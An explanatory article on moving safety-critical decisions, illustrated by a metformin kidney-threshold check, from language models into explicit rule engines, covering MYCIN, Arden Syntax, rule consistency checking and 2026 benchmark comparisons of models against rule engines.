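# Moving safety-critical decisions out of learned models into explicit rule systems

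## How rule systems and language models are combined

A hybrid system is software in which written rules make a decision, while a language model reads the incoming notes and writes the explanation. Designers use this approach when a wrong decision can seriously hurt someone. Most of the long-run evidence on it comes from medicine.

A rule is an instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this" that a person can read and has written or at least approved. A rule engine is a program that applies rules to a set of facts and always gives the same output for the same facts. A fact is a typed value that a rule can test, such as a laboratory result with its unit and date. A sentence in a doctor's note that mentions the result is not yet a fact. After each decision, the engine can store a decision record containing the facts it used, the rules that fired (those whose conditions were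 met), the version of the rules and the outcome.

A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, not from a list of instructions, so nobody can normally open it and point to the line responsible for an answer. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a learned model that works with text.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Recital 12, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act, excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" from the law's definition of AI. It also counts knowledge-based systems as AI if they infer from encoded knowledge, so a large medical rule base could arguably count as AI or not. Adding a language model brings the combined system under the definition, since a language model plainly infers.

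### A prescription for metformin

The example used throughout the discussion below is a clinician who wants to start metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, in a patient whose kidneys work poorly. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), revised the drug's label to base this decision on eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The older label relied on blood creatinine alone. The eGFR calculation also includes characteristics such as age and sex, and gives a better estimate of kidney function.

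Under the revised label, nobody with an eGFR below 30 should take metformin, and clinicians should not start it in patients between 30 and 45. A patient who already takes the drug and later falls into that range may stay on it if the clinician judges the benefits worth the risks. These rules are already close to being a program. An eGFR of 38 means "do not start" for a new patient and "reassess" for an existing one, so the engine needs a record of whether the patient already takes metformin. It also needs the date of the test, because under the label, eGFR should be measured at least once a year. Suppose this patient is new to the drug and has a recent eGFR of 27.

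Article 7 of the AI Act offers a workable test of whether a decision is safety-critical. It lists criteria that the Commission must weigh before adding a use of AI to the law's high-risk category. They include how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether the person affected can realistically opt out, how much weaker that person's position is than that of whoever runs the system, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. Under the law, harm to health or safety never counts as easy to reverse. The metformin decision scores high on nearly all of these criteria. The patient bears the consequences of an error, not the clinician or the software vendor, and few patients could check a kidney threshold for themselves. An error could also reach many people, since about 14.4 million people in the United States received the drug from outpatient pharmacies in 2014.

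### From the record to the explanation

A hybrid system would handle the prescription in four steps. The language model reads the patient's record and fills in the facts. The rule engine applies the rules to those facts. Depending on the result, the system then warns the clinician, blocks the order or lets it through. Finally, a language model, in the role of narrator, turns the decision record into prose.

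Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system of this kind, MedDEx, for treatment guidelines, including those for lung cancer. They write it as four equations:

$$(\hat{s}, e) = M(\text{READ}, x, P)$$

$$s = \hat{s} \cup F(e)$$

$$O = R(s)$$

$$y = M(\text{WRITE}, x, s, G_O)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's record, $P$ is the list of conditions that the guideline tests, and $M$ is the language model. The model returns $\hat{s}$, which gives a value from a fixed list for each condition it can read directly from the record. It also returns $e$, the raw evidence for conditions that must be calculated. The rules $F$ calculate these conditions; for lung cancer, they work out the stage from findings about the tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread. The rule executor $R$ then follows the guideline's decision graph from its entry point to an end point and returns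 $O$, the set of decisions that the guideline permits there. Finally, the model writes the treatment plan $y$ with the matching guideline text $G_O$ in its prompt.

Since $R$ makes no model calls, the same patient state $s$ always leads down the same path. But this doesn't protect against errors in $s$ itself. If the model misreads the record and enters an eGFR of 72 instead of 27, the engine will correctly apply the guideline to the wrong value. A smaller gap is that the model chooses when the guideline leaves several options open, so part of the decision stays with the model. MedDEx also has no acting step, because Lu and colleagues ran it on benchmark cases rather than in a clinic.

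### Three ways to divide the work

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) lists thirteen other ways to combine rules and models, most drawn from applications of a single rule engine, FrameX. Three are relevant here, and they differ mainly in what the model is allowed to decide.

In one combination, the rules make the decision and the model expresses it in plain language. In the catalogue's example, an applicant, Nora, asks whether she has a place on a master's programme. The model turns her question into three fields (the kind of question, the programme and the applicant), and the engine runs the request only if each field matches an entry on a closed list. Rules derive "admitted" or "not admitted", and a second model call puts the result into a friendly sentence. A program beside the engine records whether the sentence contains the decision word, and a rule accepts the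 sentence only if it does. But "not admitted" contains "admitted", so a sentence rejecting Nora would pass even if the rules had admitted her. Handschuh and colleagues point this out and advise asking the model for the decision word in a separate field, for an exact comparison. They also warn that if the model mistranslates the question, the result is a correct answer to a question Nora didn't ask.

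In the reverse arrangement, the model proposes an action and the rules can veto it. For example, an assistant drafts the metformin order, a rule blocks it because the eGFR is 27, and the assistant receives the reason and tries something else. In the catalogue's version, a task allows the model some actions, such as looking up Nora's entry requirements, and blocks others, such as sending her an offer. Each refusal goes back to the model until the model reaches a limit of four steps. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) describes a clinical assistant with a similar layer, in which fixed safety rules check the text before the clinician gets a response; words such as "crepitus" and "necrotizing" map to a critical-infection protocol. A veto limits the damage a model can do, but it does not ensure that the accepted proposals are good, and it catches only the failures that the rule writers foresaw. If the assistant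 switches from metformin to another unsuitable drug that no rule covers, the order goes through.

A language model can also draft rules before any patient appears, for an engine to run later. For example, it can write the eGFR rule from the FDA's text. In the catalogue's example, a model turns the policy sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into a formal rule. A checker then tests the rule's syntax, confirms that it produces only the permitted kind of conclusion, and runs it on cases the model has not seen. A person decides whether to adopt it. Lu and colleagues used a similar process. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the MedDEx rules, and the researchers tested the code, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the evaluation. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) also uses language models to help build executable clinical rules from statistical evidence and medical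 knowledge. A rule drafted this way can pass every test and still be wrong in a situation the tests don't cover.

Actual systems mix these designs, sometimes in ways that affect safety. *A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (Kiruluta, 2025) describes a triage design in which a decision tree returns a risk category and a record of the tests that led to it, and a language model reads the notes and rephrases the result. The rules determine the risk category, but the model may then suggest next steps, including starting treatment or sending the patient home, based partly on its own training. The model can therefore make an unsafe suggestion after the rules have been applied. The trees may also be learned from data, in which case people can read the rules but did not write them.

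The sections below mainly cover hybrids, in which rules decide and a language model reads the case and explains the outcome. A hybrid isn't always better. Handschuh and colleagues found that a model alone did about as well in several situations, such as short rule sets and clean documents with a strong model. They recommend a hybrid when the decision needs a proof or an audit trail, when some actions must never happen, when the rules are numerous or change often, when the answer requires adding up many items, or when a weaker model must be used. The metformin check involves one patient and a couple of thresholds, and a current model with the right facts would very probably get it right. The reasons to use a rule engine there are the audit trail and the need to prevent certain actions entirely, which have little to do with how hard the question is.

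An audit trail in a hybrid system has to cover the model as well as the rules. FrameX stores every model answer with its date, the model's name and the messages the model received, and can replay the decision later without calling the model again. An investigator can then tell whether a bad outcome came from a misread record or a bad rule.

### Why medicine has the longest record

In the early 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics, and that could explain its advice from those rules. *The iOSC3 System*, a paper on a later system for cardiac patients, repeats a description of MYCIN as the first convincing demonstration of the rule-based approach in clinical decision support. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* defines these systems as software that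 matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised body of medical knowledge and gives the clinician recommendations for that patient. The systems of the 1970s were slow, connected poorly to other hospital systems and often stayed in universities. According to *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems*, this changed in the 1990s and 2000s because electronic health records let the rules use each patient's data. Today these systems are often part of the software clinicians use to place orders, and an alert can appear as the clinician types "metformin". Hospitals can log each alert and what the clinician did next, which has given researchers decades of data on how people respond to rules. Studies cited in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* found that clinicians overrode between 62% and 95% of alerts.

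### The deterministic clinical core

In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose building clinical AI around a "deterministic clinical core", a rule-based or partly rule-based component that holds the clinical logic. They favour this design because the core behaves reproducibly, its owners control each update and auditors can inspect it. They concede that it may look old-fashioned in the age of large models.

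The language model here serves as a "contextual validator", a different role from the one it has in MedDEx. It compares the core's output with the patient's situation and looks for mismatches, using both stable information (diagnoses, allergies, current drugs) and recent events. In the metformin case, it might flag that the eGFR of 27 dates from an acute illness and that a newer test is pending. Suspicious cases then pass through several stages: cheap models sort the incoming material, mid-range models screen it, the most capable models assess the ambiguous or risky cases, and people review only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. The intermediate stages filter out false alarms, which would soon overwhelm human reviewers if every suspicious case went straight to them.

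The model's authority grows in stages. At first it may only observe and flag. Once there is evidence that it is reliable, it may make recommendations and help draft messages, which a person reviews. Finally, it may take limited direct action in narrowly defined uses, under continued supervision. Zabolotnii and colleagues also list measurements for each layer, including the share of clinical scenarios that the rules cover and the share of AI outputs that reviewers change.

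The paper argues for this design without testing it in an experiment, and presents its measurements as a framework that still needs empirical validation. Part of the argument relies on reviews that found language models too unreliable to make high-stakes decisions on their own, a premise that weakens as models improve. The points about reproducibility, control over updates and inspection are stronger because they would apply even to a model that made no more mistakes than the rules.

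Before installing such a core, a hospital would want to know whether written rules decide better than a current language model given identical facts, and whether a model can find the right eGFR, with the right date, in a messy record. Someone has to choose whether the engine warns the clinician or blocks the order, and warnings do little good if clinicians have stopped reading them. Someone also has to notice when a regulator changes the thresholds, and rewrite the rules without breaking others. When the system refuses an order, the narrator writes a paragraph for the clinician. The hospital would want to know whether that paragraph names the facts and rules that produced the refusal, and whether reading it leads to a better decision.

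## How a rule engine reaches and records a decision

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, had two main parts, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls the knowledge base and the inference engine. The knowledge base held the medical rules, and the inference engine was the general code that applied them. This split let the team change a rule without rewriting the program, and most rule engines still keep rules and code separate. An engine takes in facts, tests its rules against them and resolves any conflicts between the rules that apply. It then returns a decision and records it.

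### Facts and conditions

Every fact needs a type before a rule can test it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the 65 kinds of fact that MYCIN could use in 1975. Some, such as the identity of a bacterium, could have only one true value. Others, such as a patient's drug allergies, could have several, and the rest had yes-or-no answers. MYCIN also stored the answers it would accept for each fact and the unit for each number. Checking entries against the accepted answers would reject an eGFR of "poor", but it would not catch 72 entered in place of 27, because both are plausible numbers.

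One MYCIN rule excluded a drug under consideration if it was one of five antibiotics, including erythromycin and vancomycin, and the patient had meningitis. MYCIN tested a rule's conditions in order and dropped the rule as soon as one failed or the clinician answered "unknown".

Not firing when a test result is missing is reasonable for a rule that looks for evidence of a disease, since a missing result shouldn't count as evidence, but it is dangerous for a rule that prohibits something. A rule against prescribing metformin below an eGFR of 30 won't fire if nobody has measured the eGFR, and the order will go through unless another rule covers missing results.

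### Forward and backward chaining

One rule's conclusion can be another rule's condition. In A-S Medication Solutions' *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2026), a current US label for the drug, severe kidney impairment means an eGFR below 30, and it is one of the conditions that rule metformin out. An engine could hold this as two rules:

- If the eGFR is below 30, the patient has severe kidney impairment.
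- If the patient has severe kidney impairment, metformin is contraindicated (the patient must not take it).

Forward chaining starts from the facts. When an eGFR of 27 arrives from the laboratory, the engine derives that the patient has severe kidney impairment, adds this to its facts, and then derives that metformin is contraindicated. The engine stops when no further rule can fire. Forward chaining suits warnings that should appear whenever a bad result comes in, even if nobody is ordering anything.

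Backward chaining starts from a question. When a clinician orders metformin, the engine looks for a rule whose conclusion is "contraindicated". That rule depends on kidney impairment, which depends on the eGFR, so the engine looks up the eGFR or prompts the clinician for it. With the same facts and these two rules, forward and backward chaining give the same answer.

MYCIN mainly used backward chaining. Its top rule depended on whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment. To settle this, the program had to work out whether an organism was causing significant disease. Under one rule, an organism found in a normally sterile part of the body was probably doing so. MYCIN had no rule for inferring where a sample came from, so it asked the clinician. It also asked for laboratory results, and tried to infer them only if the clinician didn't have them. For matters of judgement, such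 as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first. An engine that works backwards requests only the facts it needs, which mattered a lot when the clinician had to type in every answer.

### Decision tables and decision graphs

Rule writers can also write the logic as a table, with one row for each combination of facts and the resulting decision in the last column. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, describes a program that generated such tables from the rules of ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on experimental cancer treatments. Both the engineers and the cancer specialists found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of separate rules.

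A decision graph puts the tests in a fixed order. A metformin graph might begin with "Is there a recent eGFR?", branch to "Is it below 30?" and continue until it reaches an end point. MedDEx, the treatment-guideline system built by Lu and colleagues, works this way, and the path from entry point to end point can serve as the core of the decision record. If the branches at each test don't overlap, a patient can reach only one end point, so the rules can't contradict each other. But a new exception may have to go into several branches, and a graph with many layers of exceptions can become very large.

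### Arden Syntax

Hospitals began to build large collections of rules in the 1970s and 1980s, each in its own format. In 1989, Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center held a retreat at Arden Homestead on how to share them, which led to a common language called Arden Syntax. The first version appeared in 1992, and HL7, a standards body for health data, later took over the language.

A rule in this language is a Medical Logic Module, a text file with enough logic for one decision. HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems Version 2.8* (2011), a draft of the standard, includes a module that checks for penicillin allergy. Its four working parts are:

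- **Evoke:** an order for any penicillin starts the module.
- **Data:** the module reads the patient's last recorded penicillin allergy.
- **Logic:** if there is one, the module concludes "true".
- **Action:** on "true", it writes a caution that includes the recorded allergy.

Each module also has a version, an author, a revision date and a status (testing, research, production or expired). Another field names the specialist who validated the module for the hospital using it. A hospital that shares a module must leave this field blank, and the borrowing hospital fills it in and accepts responsibility for the module's use.

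A module's logic is easier to share than its database queries, because hospitals store allergies and test results under different names. The module keeps these queries inside curly brackets, and each hospital that borrows it has to replace them with its own. Edition 3.0 of Arden Syntax, released for trial use in December 2023, adds support for FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Edition 3.0* (2023). This should reduce the rewriting where hospitals use FHIR in the same way.

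Limiting each module to one decision is awkward for treatment that lasts several days. Under the metformin label, some patients must stop the drug for a scan that uses iodinated contrast dye, have their eGFR checked 48 hours after the scan, and restart if their kidney function is stable. In Arden Syntax, this would probably take several modules with different triggers. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* lists six languages, including PROforma, that can describe such a sequence as a single plan.

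### Combining the metformin rules

The label provides most of what an engine needs to check a new metformin prescription. Here is a small rule set based on it, with eGFR in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The patient is at least 10 years old and has type 2 diabetes | May start metformin |
| N1 | There is no eGFR from the past 12 months | Do not start yet |
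| N2 | The eGFR is below 30 | Do not start |
| N3 | The patient does not already take metformin, and the eGFR is at least 30 but below 45 | Do not start |

Turning the label into rules takes some judgement. The label requires an eGFR before treatment but doesn't specify how recent it must be, so the 12-month limit in N1 comes from the yearly test for patients already on the drug. N3 is stricter than the label, which advises against starting treatment in this range but doesn't forbid it.

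For the patient with an eGFR of 27, P1 and N2 both fire and give opposite answers. The simplest safe way to settle this is a policy that access-control software calls deny-overrides, in which one prohibition defeats any number of permissions:

$$\text{may start} = P1 \land \neg(N1 \lor N2 \lor N3)$$

The symbols $\land$, $\lor$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". If no permission fires, the answer is also no.

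ONCOCIN resolved conflicts between rules by their order. It tried "initial" rules first, then "normal" rules, then "default" rules, and stopped once a rule had set a value. An ordered list is convenient for usual values with a few exceptions, but moving a rule can change the decision. Under deny-overrides, the order makes no difference, so a hospital can add a prohibition without working out where to put it. However, a prohibition written too broadly will deny the drug to patients who should get it, and no permission elsewhere can override it, so any exception has to be written into the prohibition itself.

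### Exceptions to exceptions

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, consider a requirement, A, with an exemption, B. A further condition, C, cancels the exemption, and another, D, lifts the requirement in every case. They translate this into a formula that is true when the person meets the requirement or is exempt from it:

$$(B \land \neg C) \lor D \lor A$$

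Their example is an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), but not for orbital missions (C), and anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt whatever their age or mission (D). Suppose a 60-year-old with 999 hours and no licence applies for an orbital mission. A is false because the applicant has no licence, C cancels the age exemption, and D is false because the applicant is one hour short, so the applicant fails but would pass with one more flight hour.

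A rule with chained exceptions can be ambiguous in ordinary English. "Required unless B, unless C" could mean that C cancels the exemption, or that C is a second exemption. If B and C are both true, the person must meet the requirement on the first reading but not on the second. Whoever writes the rule as a formula has to choose one reading. The engine then evaluates the formula the same way every time, whereas some language models make mistakes on these chains.

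### Finding contradictions and gaps before use

Running test patients through the rules exposes some faults but rarely covers every case. Suwa and colleagues defined four faults that a program can look for in the rules themselves. Two rules that can fire for the same case conflict if their results are incompatible and are redundant if their results are the same. One rule subsumes another if it gives the same result under looser conditions. A rule is missing if a case needs a decision and no rule supplies one.

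Their program listed every combination of values for the facts that a group of rules used, and marked which rules fired for each. In one example, an engineer had just added one rule and deleted another in the group that set the dose of a cancer drug. The group used three facts with two possible values each, which gave eight combinations. The program found a conflict in one combination, a redundant pair of rules in another, and no rule at all for two others.

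An expert still had to review the list, because only conflicts were certain to be errors. A "missing" rule might concern an impossible patient, such as an infant with alcoholism. Redundant rules can be harmless until someone updates one but not the other. They cause more trouble in a system like MYCIN, which gave its conclusions numerical degrees of certainty, because two copies of a rule count the same evidence twice.

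*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes a later program, CHECK, which also looked for rules that depend on each other in a circle and for conditions that nothing can satisfy. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) report in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* that CHECK found gaps that both the engineer and the expert had overlooked.

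Listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because three yes-or-no facts give 8 rows and 30 give more than a billion. A constraint solver avoids the list by taking a set of conditions and either finding values that satisfy all of them or proving that no such values exist. The engine that Simpson and colleagues describe uses a solver that can handle numbers as well as yes-or-no facts.

An engineer checks for contradictions by asking the solver for a case in which two rules fire with opposite results, and for gaps by asking for a case in which no rule fires. A proof that no such case exists covers every patient the facts can describe, which no number of test cases could do.

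The metformin label has a gap of this kind. It advises against starting the drug when the eGFR is "between 30 to 45", but calls for a review of existing patients only when it falls "below 45". It is unclear what should happen to a new patient at exactly 45. Suppose a programmer writes kidney rules for values below 30, from 30 up to but not including 45, and above 45. With $e$ as the eGFR, the engineer would ask the solver to satisfy:

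$$\neg(e < 30) \land \neg(30 \le e < 45) \land \neg(e > 45)$$

The only solution is $e = 45$. If the programmer instead included 45 in both the "do not start" range and the "may start" range, the solver would report 45 as a contradiction. The solver can't determine which range 45 belongs in, so a clinician has to decide. The four-rule set above lets a patient with an eGFR of 45 start. A coverage check on that set might miss the problem, because P1 has no kidney condition and fires for that patient anyway.

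### Two decision records

Now suppose two 61-year-olds with type 2 diabetes want to start metformin, one with an eGFR of 44 and the other with 46. The engine would store records like these:

| Field | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Start metformin | Start metformin |
| Time of decision | 4 December 2026, 10:15 | 4 December 2026, 10:20 |
| Age | 61 | 61 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Yes |
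| Already takes metformin | No | No |
| eGFR | 44 | 46 |
| Date of eGFR test | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Rules that fired | P1, N3 | P1 |
| Rules that did not fire | N1, N2 | N1, N2, N3 |
| Combination policy | Deny-overrides | Deny-overrides |
| Outcome | **Do not start** | **May start** |
| Rule set | Version 1.0, from the label effective 4 February 2026 | Version 1.0, from the label effective 4 February 2026 |

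The record should include the rules that did not fire, because patient B may start metformin only if none of the prohibitions applies. "May start" covers only the conditions that the rules test. The label rules out metformin for patients with metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, and advises against it in liver disease. This rule set tests for neither, so a patient with liver disease and an eGFR of 46 would get the same answer as patient B.

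### What determinism guarantees

Because the engine is deterministic, it returns "do not start" for every patient whose facts match patient A's, regardless of who places the order or how the clinician phrases the request.

An investigator can also replay a decision months later, provided the record holds the facts the engine used, the version of the rules and the original time, which is easy to forget. For example, one of HL7's sample modules checks doses of gentamicin, an antibiotic that patients with poor kidney function need in lower daily doses. The module calculates the patient's age from the current date and reads the latest kidney test from the past week. If someone reran it on the live database a month later, it would find a newer test or none at all, and might give a different answer.

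The third benefit is that anyone who can read the rules can inspect the decision. They can see that N3 stopped patient A and work out that an eGFR of 45 would have changed the outcome.

A rule engine can follow its rules correctly and still reach a wrong decision if the facts or the rules are wrong. Simpson and colleagues, whose company is piloting its engine on UK immigration cases, guarantee only that the engine carries out the rules correctly as written. In the gentamicin module, the formula for the first dose includes the patient's weight, but the formula for the daily dose appears to leave it out. For a 70 kg patient whose kidneys clear 20 millilitres per minute, the module would recommend 119 mg followed by 0.75 mg a day, whereas multiplying by weight gives 52.5 mg a day. The module is only a sample with the status "testing", but an engine would repeat the error for every such patient,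 and each replay would show that it had followed the rule.

A deterministic engine can still give unreasonable answers near a threshold. Patients A and B get opposite answers although their results differ by only 2, while a patient with an eGFR of 31 gets the same answer as patient A. eGFR is an estimate, so patients A and B may have equally good kidney function. Rounding can also change the answer. A result of 44.6 means "do not start", but if the laboratory rounds it to 45 before sending it, the patient may start.

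The evidence doesn't establish an exact cutoff either. In *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, an interview published by the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases, a researcher who had reviewed the published studies said it was still unclear exactly how much kidney disease is compatible with taking metformin. A hospital could add a rule that calls for a repeat test when the eGFR is between 42 and 48. That would create two new thresholds, but crossing either one would lead to a second test rather than directly to the opposite decision.

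## Language models and rule engines applying the same rules

The usual argument for giving a decision to a rule engine is that a language model with the same facts and rules would sometimes misapply the rules. A model is unlikely to make that mistake with the metformin check, but guidelines with many branches and rules whose exceptions have exceptions are harder. In 2026, researchers compared models with rule engines on both.

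### Treatment guidelines

Lu and colleagues tested MedDEx, their treatment-guideline system, on three benchmarks. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 decision trees. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases and 440 guideline trees, and systems must give the path through the tree as well as the conclusion. LungCURE has 1,000 real lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, each with the treatment plan the patient's clinician wrote. The tests used small open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1). In most of the competing systems, these models applied the guideline themselves.

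The benefit of running the guideline as code varied widely between benchmarks. On MEGA-CDP with Qwen3, MedDEx scored 96.3 out of 100 for agreement with the reference conclusion, against 83.7 for the best system in which the model applied the guideline. On MedGUIDE, it led by less than half a point because the rules often left several possible answers for the model to choose from. On LungCURE, its treatment plans agreed best with the clinicians' plans in five of the six combinations of model and language. In the sixth, another system that used rules to choose the treatment scenario did better.

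MedDEx also turns the record into typed facts, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the rules. For a more direct comparison, Lu and colleagues gave a model and the rule executor identical patient facts and the correct cancer stage. Each had to choose one of nine treatment scenarios, such as "metastatic, no driver mutation, first treatment". (A driver mutation helps a cancer grow, and some drugs target such mutations.) The table gives the share of cases in which the choice matched the reference.

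| Who chose the scenario | All cases | Not metastatic | Metastatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Model with step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Model with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Rule executor | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

Most of the gap comes from metastatic cancer, which five of the nine scenarios cover. The executor distinguishes these five with a fixed sequence of checks on mutations, earlier treatment and the number of tumours. On a coarser measure that grouped related scenarios, the model with step-by-step reasoning tied with the executor at 94.2%. It usually found the right group but picked the wrong scenario within it. The worked examples made the results much worse, even though their labels came from the executor's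 decisions.

The 79.9% measures agreement with scenarios that a keyword program extracted from the clinicians' plans, not how accurately the executor followed the guideline. Some clinicians may have had good reasons to depart from the guideline, and the program may have misread some plans. No independent expert judged which choice was right. The 20-point difference is more informative because the model and the executor were compared with the same reference, but much of it disappeared in the final plans. When Lu and colleagues let the model choose from the bare list of scenarios, the weakest useful prompt they tried, agreement between the final plan and the clinician's fell by only 4.7 points.

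The small size of the tested models is a bigger limitation. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the MedDEx rules, but Lu and colleagues didn't test either as the decision-maker. A model that can turn a guideline into working code can probably apply it to a patient far more reliably than a model with 7 billion parameters can. The 20-point gap is therefore relevant mainly to hospitals that have to run a small model on their own computers and can't use the strongest models of late 2026.

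### The same rules with worse facts

Lu and colleagues also kept the executor unchanged and removed, one after another, the parts of MedDEx that prepare its facts. The full system matched the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases, down from the earlier 79.9% largely because it now had to work out the cancer's stage from the record. The match rate was 65.3% without the calculator that derives the stage from the tumour findings, and 54.5% without a separate model call for staging. When the executor received a free-text description of the patient and the model's guess at the stage, it matched the reference in only 24.7% of cases.

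So an engine with poor facts did far worse than a small model with good ones. A hospital that moves its decisions into rules but feeds them free text could make its system less accurate. In another comparison, when rules calculated the stage, replacing free text with typed facts also raised the agreement score for the final plan, from 48.9 to 57.6. Moving the stage calculation from the model to the rules added only 1.7 to 2.7 points.

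### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson and colleagues tested stronger models on a narrower problem. They gave each model the text of the rules and a set of typed facts, and asked whether the person or claim qualified. The 225 cases covered two real requirements for UK citizenship, the invented law on spacecraft crews and a made-up construction insurance policy. In March 2026, the leading models answered all the citizenship cases correctly. Models made mistakes when exceptions had their own exceptions.

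Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of the 68 spacecraft cases wrong, while GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. Claude failed all ten attempts at each of the seven, so taking the majority answer from several runs would not have helped. In one case, it rejected a 59-year-old applicant with exactly 1,000 flight hours, apparently because it mixed up the exemptions for experienced pilots and older applicants.

Simpson and colleagues then tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. Opus 4.6's wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but its wrong approvals rose from zero to 20. Some of the wrongly approved applicants had 499 flight hours when the law required 500, and others had expired medical certificates. Accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. In the metformin case, a wrong approval is the more dangerous error, because it gives the drug to a patient whose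 kidneys can't clear it. This was only one prompt, though, and GPT-5.4 made a single mistake with it.

When the researchers repeated the tests in April, some of the failures had disappeared. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 spacecraft cases right under the same model name. GPT-5.4 had missed 2 of 58 insurance cases in March and now missed none, even with 16 new cases added. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse, dropping from 62 correct spacecraft cases to 60. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat its tests.

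Simpson and colleagues attribute these shifts to unannounced changes in the models. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 4.6's 70 wrong answers in a row, but it could easily explain Sonnet's two extra mistakes. Errors in the test code could also explain the shifts. An earlier version cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and counted them as wrong, so the model scored 27% instead of 64% on one set of cases. The researchers also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 because they couldn't reproduce it.

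The engine's score of 225 out of 225 was guaranteed because the correct answers came from the same formal rules that the engine ran. The score shows only that the engine's answers are consistent with those rules. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which sells the engine.

Once the best models had caught up on the insurance cases, the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. The engine got all 20 right, and so did GPT-5.4 on its low reasoning setting. On its default setting, GPT-5.4 answered without extended reasoning and missed one. Sonnet 4.6 missed the same case, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed it and one other. In the case all three missed, builders caused damage while reaching a defective part. The project was large enough to qualify for extra cover, but an earlier condition had excluded the claim. A perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 84%.

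A test on LegalBench, a public benchmark of legal reasoning, is more useful because other people had set the correct answers. Sonnet 4.6 turned each case into typed facts, and the engine applied the rules. This hybrid got 94.8% of 949 cases right, compared with 91.8% for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 92.6% for Opus 4.7 alone. Its lead was clearest on legal tests with several parts. For example, it scored 95.7% on deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay, compared with 74.5% for Sonnet alone. Its lead over the two Claude models on six tasks the researchers drew at random was small enough to be due to chance.

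Even this comparison somewhat favoured the hybrid. The researchers refined the hybrid's instructions on practice cases, while the models working alone got the benchmark's standard prompts. For the three tasks the researchers picked by hand, including hearsay, the practice cases included the ones they later used for scoring.

### Which arguments survive better models

The accuracy argument for rule engines weakens as models improve. When the written rule defines the right answer and the facts are correct, an engine makes no mistakes, so its accuracy advantage can't exceed the model's error rate. By April 2026, the best models had error rates at or near zero on most of Simpson and colleagues' cases. Neither they nor Lu and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026 as decision-makers, and those models would probably do better.

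Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate, however. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, a hospital would need about 30,000 test cases in a row without a mistake. Even at one error in 10,000, checking once for each of the 14.4 million Americans who received metformin in 2014 would produce about 1,440 wrong answers. A solver can check a rule set for every possible patient, but no comparable proof exists for a large language model. A hybrid still needs testing because the model that reads the record has its own error rate.

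Another argument for rule engines is stability. A hospital that approved a hosted model in March might unknowingly be using a different one in April, which could be better or worse. The problem is smaller for an open model that the hospital runs itself, as Lu and colleagues did, because its weights change only when the hospital changes them. Even then, small changes to a prompt can affect results a lot. On one LegalBench contract task, GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% with the standard prompt, which included worked examples, and 92.9% when Simpson and colleagues removed the examples. A rule engine has no prompt, although the model that supplies its facts does.

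The argument about audits is also strong. One patient in the LungCURE cases had had a small lung tumour removed and had cancer in one nearby lymph node. A system that competed with MedDEx recorded the node as clear, and an investigator could see that the mistake came from reading the record. If a model goes from the record to the treatment in one step, the investigator has to guess where it went wrong. A hospital could make the model list its facts and the rules it applied, but someone would have to run those rules to check that they lead to the model's answer, and software that did this automatically would be a rule engine.

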